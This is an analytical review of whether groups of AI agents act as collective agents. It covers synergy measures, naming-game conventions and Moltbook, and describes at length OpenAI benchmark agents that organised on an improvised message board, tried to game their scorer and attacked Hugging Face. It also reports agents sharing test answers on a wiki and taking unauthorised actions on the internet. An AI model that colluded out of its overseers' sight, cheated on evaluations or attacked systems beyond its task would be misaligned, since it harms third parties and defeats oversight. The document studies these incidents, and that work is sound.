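A swarm of AI agents may have less competition to suppress. If the agents are copies of one model, an agent that outdoes the others doesn't leave more descendants unless developers train the next model on the results. If they do, and each agent is scored on its own work, training can favour agents that take credit or computing time from the others. If the whole group gets one score, an agent can do well only when the group does, and training acts on the group much as natural selection acts on a body. But an agent that does nothing then gets the same score as one that does all the work.

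Other arrangements could have a similar effect. Developers could let only a coordinator start new agents, which would keep any one agent from filling the swarm with its own copies. Agents that check and reject one another's work would resemble the honeybees. Developers have good reasons to do this, because a team whose members undermine each other isn't much use. But agents that no longer compete with one another have less reason to resist or expose a plan that serves the group and harms people.

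### Virtual governors

*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor*, a July 2026 preprint, argues that the members of a leaderless system are aligned to a "virtual governor", an objective that exists only in the signals connecting them and that none of them needs to hold.

The name comes from electrical power grids. Generators on the same grid share a frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply. Suppose a grid runs at 50 cycles a second and has two generators, each of which adds 100 megawatts for every drop of 0.1 cycles a second. If demand rises by 100 megawatts, the frequency settles at 49.95 and each generator adds 50 megawatts. Supply matches demand again, although neither generator has any information about total demand or the other generator. Prices work in a similar way. When a shortage makes bread more expensive, bakers bake more and shoppers buy less.

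The preprint argues that all leaderless coordination must work this way. Members that don't represent the group's goal can correct a departure from it only if they receive some signal of it. The signal has to turn a problem for the whole into pressure on each part, so that each part helps the whole by relieving its own pressure. People can then redirect the system by changing its signals, for example by taxing pollution or altering the voltage pattern in a flatworm. The preprint predicts that AI agents joining the economy will become aligned with whatever governor the economy's signals create, which may pursue a goal that no person or firm intended.

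These claims don't rest on a new experiment, but the flatworm results do support the idea that changing a shared signal can change what a group builds, without anyone adjusting its members one by one. The general argument applies less widely than the preprint suggests, because it covers only members that don't represent the group's goal. Language-model agents can represent that goal, since anyone can write it down and send it to them.

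The preprint also infers goals from balance too quickly. Prices can balance supply and demand even when total demand follows no consistent preferences, as Debreu and others showed. The preprint compares its governor to the "dictator" in Arrow's theorem, but Arrow's dictator is a member of the group, and the theorem doesn't imply that a group without such a member has a hidden dictator instead. Another of the preprint's examples is the centre of gravity of a hollow sphere, but if that is a governor, having one tells us very little about whether something is an agent.

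The more useful suggestion is to look for the signal that the group's members respond to. A group of coding agents may all be responding to the same test score or budget, and changing that number could redirect the group with less work than retraining every agent. Critch made a similar point when he proposed easing competition for every company instead of restraining one.

### Does talk of goals add anything?

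Levin says molecular biologists tend to like his engineering metaphors and dislike his mental ones. They worry that he is applying words like "cognition" to things that mechanisms already explain. For instance, feedback control can explain how a tube returns to its proper size without referring to goals. Levin defines an agent as a system that takes measurements, compares them with a set point and tries to reduce the difference. A thermostat seems to meet this definition, although Kenton and colleagues deny that a thermostat alone is an agent. Levin even attributes a minimal goal to a bowling ball, arguing that a roller coaster's builder must get things up the hill but can rely on them to come down by themselves.

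He answers that philosophers can't settle which systems have goals by reasoning alone. People once thought it a mistake to apply the same laws to the Earth and the sky. In his view, the right description is the one that helps most with prediction, control and discovery, and Levin Lab credits this approach with 30 years of experiments that competing views had not suggested. This standard is close to Dennett's test. The record of experiments is weaker evidence, because a mistaken idea can also lead to a good experiment.

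We need the language of goals less than it first seems to explain the flatworm result. Durant and colleagues themselves describe a switch with two stable states, which explains why some worms stay two-headed and why a drug can reset them. Saying that the treated cells "want" two heads would predict the results less well, since three-quarters of the one-headed worms grow one head again. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* says that two governors are competing in these worms, but it doesn't show how that competition would produce the three-to-one split.

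Displaced organs in tadpoles make a better case for Levin. If we assume that the cells are aiming at a normal face, we can predict roughly where an eye will end up from an untried starting point, without knowing how the cells do it. The intentional stance is meant for such predictions, although the defects that never correct themselves limit how far we can trust it. The predictions don't require the cells to think. The researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that the biology will help with AI safety, and the tadpoles don't show that it will. In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, Levin places alignment among questions that people have left open for millennia, such as how much parents should control their children.

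### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

The test of reaching the same end by another route is harder to interpret for AI agents than for cells. If experimenters block one way of finishing a task and a swarm finds another, that may be because every agent has the goal in its instructions. By contrast, as far as anyone knows, no cell contains a picture of the face. To find a goal that belongs only to the group, experimenters would have to disturb a swarm whose members each know only their own part of the task.

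An operator can also copy an agent and all its notes a thousand times in moments, whereas a cell divides into two. A bad instruction in those notes goes into every copy, and no stage like the single-celled egg filters it out. But operators can compare the copies with an earlier version and restore that version, which doctors can't do with a body.

A body keeps its shape as new cells replace dead ones, and a swarm of AI agents can similarly continue its work if new agents read what the old ones wrote. But a new cell descends from cells in the same body, whereas an operator can replace half of a swarm overnight with agents built by another company. Whether the swarm keeps its goal may then depend more on its files than on which agents belong to it.

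The cells of an animal also share a body. A liver cell can't leave and thrive elsewhere, and it dies if the animal does, so it has a very strong stake in the animal's survival. An AI agent can work for several groups at once and needn't lose anything when one of them ends. It has no comparable stake in a group unless training or instructions tie its success to the group's.

Bodies are also reliable because, over a very long history, animals that grew badly left fewer offspring. A newly assembled swarm of AI agents has no such history. Levin could point to xenobots, small bodies that frog skin cells form when researchers separate them from the rest of the embryo, which can swim even though evolution never selected frogs for making them. But those cells inherited the channels and signals that let cells work together. Language models may acquire something similar from the writing of people who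 work together, though only experiments on the models can show how much.

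## How is collective behaviour measured in groups of language-model agents?

Researchers have begun to test how groups of language models behave. Several of their methods come from research on human groups. Psychologists in that field have argued since 2010 about whether a group has something like an IQ.

### The collective intelligence factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between many scores. For individuals, the largest factor, which psychologists call general intelligence, usually accounts for 30–50% of the variation in scores.

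Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. Their second study used 152 groups of two to five people and a broader set of tasks. The largest factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, more than twice as much as the next factor. A stricter calculation, which counts only the variation the tasks share, gave 31% and 35%.

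Each group's score on this factor, called *c*, also helped predict how well it would do on a new task. When the groups in the first study played checkers against a computer, their results correlated at 0.52 with *c* and only 0.18 with the members' average intelligence. Groups had a higher *c* if their members were good at reading emotions from pictures of eyes, and a lower one if a few people did most of the talking.

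Credé and Howardson argued in 2017 that the evidence for a general factor was too weak, and Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended it in a reply. By late 2019, every attempt to reproduce the factor without Woolley or her co-authors had failed at least in part, while every attempt that involved them had succeeded. Another worry is that *c* mostly reflects members' individual intelligence. *High-performing teams* quotes an estimate by Bates and Gupta that members' average IQ explains about 80% of the differences between groups.

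*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, *c*. How the members worked together predicted *c* best, followed by their individual skill and the make-up of the group. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it didn't provide the independent confirmation that was missing. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) found that a hierarchy of three factors (memory, attention and reasoning) fits the pooled data well, so a single score may hide important differences between groups.

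Even if *c* is real, it measures how well a group does on tasks set by someone else, which is no evidence that the group has goals. It also doesn't show how the members' contributions fit together within a task, which researchers study using information theory.

### Mutual information and synergy

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its usual unit is the bit, which is what we learn by finding out how a fair coin landed. In symbols,

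*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))],

where the sum covers every combination of values. If *X* and *Y* are independent, *p*(*x*, *y*) equals *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*), so every logarithm is zero and neither variable carries any information about the other.

If two people each toss a fair coin, either result alone tells us nothing about whether the coins differ, because the chance that they do is still one half. Both results together settle the question, which logicians call the exclusive-or of the two results. By contrast, if two witnesses saw the same coin land, the second report only repeats the first.

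| What we hear | Information about whether two coins differ | Information about one coin that both people saw |
|---|---|---|
| First report only | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Second report only | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both reports | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Synergy is information that the parts carry only jointly, as in the first case, and redundancy is information that each part carries by itself, as with the witnesses. Most real cases contain both, along with information that only one part has, and there are several ways to calculate how much of each there is.

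### A guessing game without communication

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used these ideas to study groups of ten agents running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate, and they don't know each other's guesses or the size of the group.

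The group often fails if every agent uses the obvious strategy of guessing the middle of the remaining range. Suppose the target is 137. If all ten agents guess 25, the total is 250, which is too high. They then all guess 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14 in successive rounds, for totals of 120, 180, 150, 130 and 140. No whole number is left between 13 and 14, so they can only alternate between the two. To win, they have to make different guesses, for example seven guessing 14 and three guessing 13.

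Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents got the rules and were advised to search by midpoints. In the persona condition, each agent also got a character to play, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind condition added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust to complement the group.

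To analyse the games, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess, then recorded only whether the result was relatively high or low. Below, *X*ᵢ is agent *i*'s result in one round, *V* is the error in the group's total, and a prime marks the next round. There are three measures:

- Emergence capacity takes two agents and splits up the information that their current guesses carry about their next ones: *I*(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ; *X*ᵢ′, *X*ⱼ′) = unique to *i* + unique to *j* + redundancy + synergy. The group's score is the median synergy over all pairs.
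- The practical criterion is *S* = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − [*I*(*X*₁; *V*′) + … + *I*(*X*₁₀; *V*′)]. It is positive if the group's current error carries more information about its next error than the members' guesses do when we add up what each carries separately.
- The coalition test calculates how much three agents jointly reveal about the group's next error, *I*₃ = *I*(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ, *X*ₖ; *V*′). It then subtracts what the most informative pair among them reveals, which leaves *G*₃.

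The practical criterion can miss synergy when agents are alike, because it subtracts the information they share once for each agent. If the group's error carries 0.5 bits about the next error and ten agents each carry the same 0.1 bits, the score is 0.5 − (10 × 0.1) = −0.5 bits.

Short records can also show synergy by chance, so Riedl recalculated the measures on shuffled copies of each record and checked whether the real scores were higher. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any lasting roles. Another rearranged short blocks of rounds, which keeps the roles but breaks up longer sequences of moves and responses.

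### What the groups did

The success rates in the three conditions did not differ significantly, but the measures did.

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Do three agents help predict the group's next error? | No | No | Yes |
| Do three agents predict it better than the best pair? | Slightly | No | No |

Only about 3.5% of the individual groups showed significant synergy by the practical criterion, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups. Their median score was about 0.07 bits above that of the shuffled records, and the scores were significantly above zero in all three conditions.

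Riedl concludes that the theory-of-mind prompt turned a collection of individuals into an integrated group. Agents given this prompt took on the most distinct roles, and theirs was the only condition in which the guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error. Adding a third agent to the best pair did not improve the prediction, so the predictability came mostly from agents being aligned with one another.

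The evidence for synergy depends on the method. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed simple trends over time, the plain and persona conditions showed synergy between pairs, and the theory-of-mind condition did not. When Riedl instead compared the groups with simulated agents that search by midpoints and never coordinate, only the theory-of-mind condition showed synergy. Riedl reasonably prefers the comparison with simulated agents because it rules out patterns that arise when everyone reacts separately to the same feedback. But the finding needs more data to support it, since it reverses under a different baseline.

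Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, but neither predicted success by itself. This fits the game, since the agents must make different guesses while aiming for the same total. A further analysis suggested that the theory-of-mind prompt slightly improved success by increasing synergy, but the effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and 100 groups per condition. The table shows how often they won.

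| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas helped all four models somewhat, but only Llama 70B improved further when told to think about the other agents. The small Llama model shows that having different members isn't enough. In each condition, at least 80% of its groups contained agents with measurably different habits, yet most of these groups swung between too high and too low until the game ended. Qwen3 reasons at length before answering, and if 8 had been too low and 9 too high, an agent might reread the rules repeatedly in search of a number in between, without realising that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating.

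The experiment covers one game, with short records and no communication. The agents in the theory-of-mind condition were told to complement the group, so the results show that a prompt can change how a group coordinates, not that such coordination appears unprompted. Riedl doesn't claim that groups beat single agents. A single player who chose the total directly could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do much better.

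### Conventions that nobody chose

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied coordination that agents are not instructed to produce. In its naming game, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population of 24, and each agent chooses one of ten letters. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Agents are shown their last five encounters but are not told that they belong to a population.

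With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter by about round 15, and the fourth took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked a Llama 3.1 agent with no history to choose 10,000 times. It picked M 50.8% of the time, consistent with no preference. By the third encounter, agents picked M 56.3% of the time. The preference appeared in how agents reacted to failed matches. After playing M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, an agent chose M 85% of the time. When the same two failures came in the reverse order, it chose Q only 45% of the time. As more agents played M, others matched with it more often and kept using it.

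Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test for bias in groups as well as in single agents. In principle, a tester could find a group's bias by testing one agent with every possible history of encounters. With two letters and five remembered encounters, there are 1,024 histories, which is manageable. With ten letters, there are ten billion, so running the group is easier.

The researchers then took populations that had settled on a letter and added agents that always played the other one. In earlier experiments with people, about 25% of a group had to be committed like this to overturn a convention. With language models, the share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established. The low figure is one agent in a population of 48, so someone who controlled a single agent could have changed what all the others did. Llama 3.1 populations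 abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have read about such games in training and learned that players are supposed to converge. They also thought consensus was trivial if agents keep any letter that has just worked. Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models, when asked, took the prompt to describe a two-player game and advised sticking with the first letter that matched. If agents had rigidly followed this advice, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. An agent following a memorised script would also have ignored the committed minority.

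That is a good explanation of how conventions change. The consensus itself is less remarkable, because a minimal mathematical model of the game produces agreement in much the same way without a language model.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, let researchers observe much larger groups outside the laboratory. Agents post, comment and vote there, much as people do on Reddit. A typical agent downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and carries it out.

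Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. The median wait for a post's first comment was 55 seconds, but 91.4% of those who posted never returned to their own threads. In 85.6% of conversations, none of the replies received a reply. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms.

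Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that the average content of each day's posts soon became almost constant, although individual posts stayed very different from one another. Agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they talked to, and no lasting leaders emerged. An average over many thousands of posts can be steady even if the agents ignore one another, so a steady daily average is not enough to show that the community has settled on a shared set of interests.

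Other researchers saw more social behaviour in the same network. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reported that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical patterns of human communities in over 4 million posts and 19 million comments, though it notes continuing debate about how many participants are human. Overall patterns of activity are also weak evidence that agents influence one another.

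The checklist probably causes some of the similarity. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to trace six changes. New rate limits and content filters changed behaviour at once, but agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the checklist. Agents that behave alike may therefore be following the same file instead of copying one another. This explanation fits norms shared by the whole site better than the community-specific norms that Feng and colleagues describe, so their disagreement with Li and colleagues remains open. It also matters that Moltbook's agents have no joint task. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did have one, and their message board had its own norms.

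### Why coordination isn't a goal

Synergy shows that a group is integrated, meaning that its members jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. But things without goals can also have synergy. For example, if somebody scrambles a message with a random key, the scrambled text and the key have perfect synergy, because together they reveal the message but neither reveals anything about it alone. Riedl likewise warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, because it also appears in very simple systems.

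A group can also have a goal but show little synergy. If a thousand copies of a model all attack the same server in the same way, each copy's actions are enough to predict what the others are doing. Because their behaviour is almost entirely redundant, the practical criterion could give them a negative score, so a low score doesn't prove that a group is harmless.

Shared conventions are no better as evidence of a goal. A population of Llama 3.1 agents moves to M from several starting points, as it would if it "wanted" M, but a ball also rolls to the bottom of a bowl from several starting points. It could help to run a causal test in which experimenters wait until everyone is using M, then announce that matching on Q now earns twice the reward. Separate agents may stay with M, like the pair in the example from Jørgensen and colleagues who both keep choosing 0, but a single agent in control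 of the whole population would switch everyone to Q. If populations moved to Q much more often than they did when the rewards were equal, they would be acting more like one agent. If they stayed with M, their agreement would be only a habit that each member has reason to keep while the others do.

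## Did the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face act as one agent?

In July 2026, agents inside OpenAI found a place to talk, as Moltbook's agents had, but they also found a joint task. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an AI system to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had improvised and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

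These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They also looked at the 533 agents that were active on the board around the peak of the attack and had been there for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of these agents joined the attack, some only briefly. About 58% of all agents that used the board during those days took part.

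Most of the agents on the board were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some of those 198 tasks can't be solved in the intended way.

Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the check worked.

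### How the agents organised themselves

The board began when an agent asked for help with a task it had decided was impossible. The agent, which had named itself PHASEONE10841 after the task, noticed that other agents were using the same internal service for installing software and left its message there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Agents gave themselves names, often based on their task numbers, and ended their questions with the name to reply to. Each message began with the same two letters, usually followed by a word that marked it as a question, an answer, an idea or an alarm. On July 9 an agent set up a mailbox for itself, but nobody ever wrote to it. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, apparently independently, and within a day others were copying it. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began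 signing important messages so that readers could check who had sent them.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim to be the owner of a job, post HOLD to make others wait, or post VETO to block a plan. In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a certain shared file. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule, so it looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later came back and thanked D.

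About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so it could work for much longer before its run ended. The older agent sent it a file of findings and let it take over. The successor, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big], decided to delegate and sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from around 20% on July 9 to 5% by July 11. In their random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face, so the group had several leaders, none of them in overall charge.

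### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run such an experiment, reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent asked it to "please honor commit" and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A's reasoning ends with a decision to go ahead, but it isn't clear whether the investigators confirmed that it ran the experiment.

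These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many volunteers had already seen the answer to their task by illegitimate means and believed the scorer would fail them for it. An agent that expects to fail gives up little by ending its run early, and the recruiters made this argument. Even an agent that agreed to stop for an experiment with a very large budget left reasoned that its chances of success were probably near zero.

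Agents with more to lose could be less willing to take risks for the others. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment prepared to run it on itself, but called it off minutes before submitting its task. It judged that the danger to its own result outweighed what the others would learn.

Sharing information was a smaller sacrifice, and agents did it freely, even when a discovery was useless for their own tasks. A selfish agent could have read everything on the board and contributed nothing, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding and found only a few explicit trades.

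### Failures of coordination and refusals

The rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found its work overwritten despite its HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint about agents that kept clogging a shared queue and ignored requests to pause. But when one volunteer tried to force its own machine to restart and never came back, the others warned against repeating the experiment.

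A few agents refused to take part or limited what they did. One recognised the activity on Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it. Another continued with the attack but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access, using an account that the group had no right to use. Another agent vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the third agent obeyed.

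Far more often, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some took their concerns to the board instead.

### Did the group have beliefs and goals?

On List's account, a group agent needs beliefs and goals of its own. The board's files and messages represented how things were, and its users sometimes corrected them. For example, agents at first thought that running out of memory made their machines restart, but the idea fell out of favour after others reported restarts with plenty of memory free. The false belief about the scorer survived because nobody on the board had evidence against it. PHASEONE10841 passed it on to its successor along with everything else, and new arrivals learned it from the board. Combining many independent guesses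 can cancel out individual errors, but these agents had all inherited the same error.

Group goals are harder to find. The board contained plans and assignments, but these belonged to particular agents, and no procedure turned them into a decision that bound everyone. Although a single veto settled the question of the email, in other cases agents ignored a HOLD without consequence. The best candidates for groups with their own goals are therefore the teams and projects that had owners and kept to their rules, such as the team with the missing file. The evidence is weaker for the board as a whole.

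### Did it survive turnover and get around obstacles?

A group agent should be able to keep its goal while its members change. The handover from PHASEONE10841 is a clear example, and so are the conventions that newcomers picked up from agents whose runs had ended. A later wave of agents found the board after July 13 and adopted its system of signatures.

The group faced a harder test at about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. The eleven agents that the investigators' analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The attack may have depended on these coordinators, but the group had also lost many ordinary members, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer, which would have been a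 reason to give up anyway.

Agents started the July 8 board after OpenAI destroyed an earlier one. They had been leaving each other notes since May, and OpenAI erased those notes in early July when it rebuilt the service that held them, without understanding their significance. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two OpenAI researchers, describes the July 8 board as the agents re-establishing what they had lost, but the new group looks more like a second group of the same kind than a continuation of the first. The old messages were gone, and PHASEONE10841 seems to have come up with the idea for the board by itself. It didn't even know about a smaller board that other agents had started about five hours before.

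The agents constantly found ways around obstacles, but Levin's test is not very informative about a group whose members nearly all had the same goal from the start. One project is better evidence, because the agents that volunteered for it had nothing to gain for themselves. The project aimed to learn how the scorer worked through experiments, but these produced results only after an agent had submitted its task, too late to help that agent. A first burst of attempts on July 9 died down. PHASEONE[big] then revived the project and appointed new owners, who recruited volunteers. Their attempts failed throughout July 10. Early on July 11, a new recruit obtained a small detail about the scorer with help from about half a dozen other agents. By then, many of the agents that had worked on the project had stopped running.

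### Does treating the group as one agent help with prediction?

We can describe the group as separate agents, each trying only to pass its own task, or as a single agent that wants a general way to fool the scorer. We can apply Dennett's test to both descriptions.

| What happened | Separate agents, each out for itself | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face once one had found a way in | Expected | Expected |
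| Agents shared discoveries that were no use to them | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Agents with little left to lose ran the riskiest experiments | Hard to explain | Expected |
| A recruiter had to press a volunteer to keep its promise | Expected | Hard to explain |
| Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait | Expected | Hard to explain |

A third description fits every row, while the first two don't. In this description, the agents are separate, and each cares mostly about its own task but also somewhat about the others' tasks. The two fully altruistic countries in the pollution example behaved like one agent. The agents on the board cared less about one another than those countries did, and they often didn't know what the other agents were doing.

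The one-agent description is still a useful shortcut. Someone using it on July 10 would have expected the group to go wherever information about the scorer seemed to be and to lose interest in places that had none. But it would have been a poor guide to what any particular agent would do or how much work the group would waste.

### Two similar cases

The July board wasn't the only one. The website collusion.wiki, which appeared in September 2026, documents about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on a little-used German wiki under more than 3,700 names. The agents had to look up facts on the web in several rounds. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for later ones, so knowing the later questions in advance helped a great deal. Many of them had the same questions as agents that had already finished. They began posting useful links on May 24, and from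 June 16 they shared answers on a large scale, making about 13,000 edits in a week. One agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup whose name began with ZZZ.

There is good evidence that these were OpenAI's agents. Many had names that identified them as OpenAI's, and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Posting stopped abruptly on June 22, a day after visits that appear to have come from OpenAI employees, and resumed only briefly on July 1 and 2. According to collusion.wiki, this was a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. It worked on different tasks and had stopped posting before the July board existed. It is also a weaker case of collective agency, because agents that swap answers can all gain directly, and the wiki contains only their posts, not the private reasoning that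 might show whether they cared about the group.

The other case involves a different company's model. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and reused them.

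AISI warns that this was a small number of events under unusual conditions, and that the agent may have believed at times that it was in a fictional test. The later agents also picked up what an earlier one had left, which is closer to inheritance than to teamwork. But the events show that agents will look for partners even without OpenAI's training or message board.

### What else could explain the cooperation?

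The simplest alternative is that the agents each had the same problem and so pursued the same goal, like people heading for the exits of a stadium. Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and had an AI model sort their apparent reasons for joining, allowing several reasons per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
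| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain access or resources that agents could share | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them, or they were taking a share of the work | 25 |
| To restart the software they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents or the collective | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully. If it is roughly right, most agents joined because the attack might help with their own tasks, and only about a quarter joined because of an assignment or a division of labour. That explains the size of the attack but not the volunteers, since agents pursuing only their own tasks would rarely sacrifice them so that others could learn which approaches fail.

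Another explanation is that most of the agents were copies of one model. About 95% of those in the attack ran the same internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies tend to have the same ideas, which may be why two agents invented the mailbox separately and why agents immediately understood one another's cryptic messages. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents plainly copied what they read on the board.

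OpenAI suspects that its own training led the agents to cooperate. It trains models to divide a task among several agents, which talk through an official tool. In a technical report published with its account of the incident, OpenAI says that some agents improvised other channels during training, even when they didn't have the tool, and that training then reinforced this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Such training would explain why agents took orders from strangers, though Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this explanation. It is compatible with the idea that the group was an agent, because it would explain where the agents' willingness to cooperate came from, much as evolution explains why the cells of a body work together.

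Some agents may also have joined the attack because others were doing it. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% on July 11, soon after one of them showed that the attack could work. The rise could have come from imitation, or from many agents separately noticing a good opportunity.

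In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it may therefore have been unusually easy to persuade, and nobody knows how more obedient agents would have reacted. Anderson thinks the events fit two overlapping descriptions. Contact with the swarm may have made each agent behave worse, or the swarm may itself have been an agent with worse aims than its members.

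### Grinbaum's "Board"

In *The Hermon Moment*, the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum (2026) takes a position between these two. He distinguishes the message board, which only stored messages, from what he calls the Board, a social entity that the agents created by using the message board. Nobody set up the Board on purpose. It outlasted individual agents and contained roles such as owner and recruiter, and its members treated what came from it as a reason to act. When KAM1196A hesitated, for example, another agent could hold it to its promise. In Grinbaum's view, the agents made the rules together, but each agent then encountered them as already in place.

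Grinbaum concludes that the Board was more than a collection of separate behaviours but less than a corporate agent. Its membership kept changing, it had no single procedure for making decisions, and nobody could hold it responsible. Different agents took the role of leader at different times. This agrees with the evidence from the vetoes and the ignored HOLDs. But his four features don't show that the Board had goals. He himself compares it to queues and markets, which also outlast and constrain their members, even though a queue has no goals.

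Grinbaum is also wary of how people told the story. Within days, news reports described a swarm, a hive mind and a "hierarchical quasi-government". He thinks some simplification is unavoidable, since nobody can read 70,000 messages and see what happened. He compares it to an ancient Jewish text that turns a gradual process into one scene, in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to sin together. PHASEONE10841's first message could easily become such a scene, although it was only a request for help. If the group is turned into a character, readers may blame a rogue collective and pay less attention to the people who built and supervised the agents.

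### What the published record can't settle

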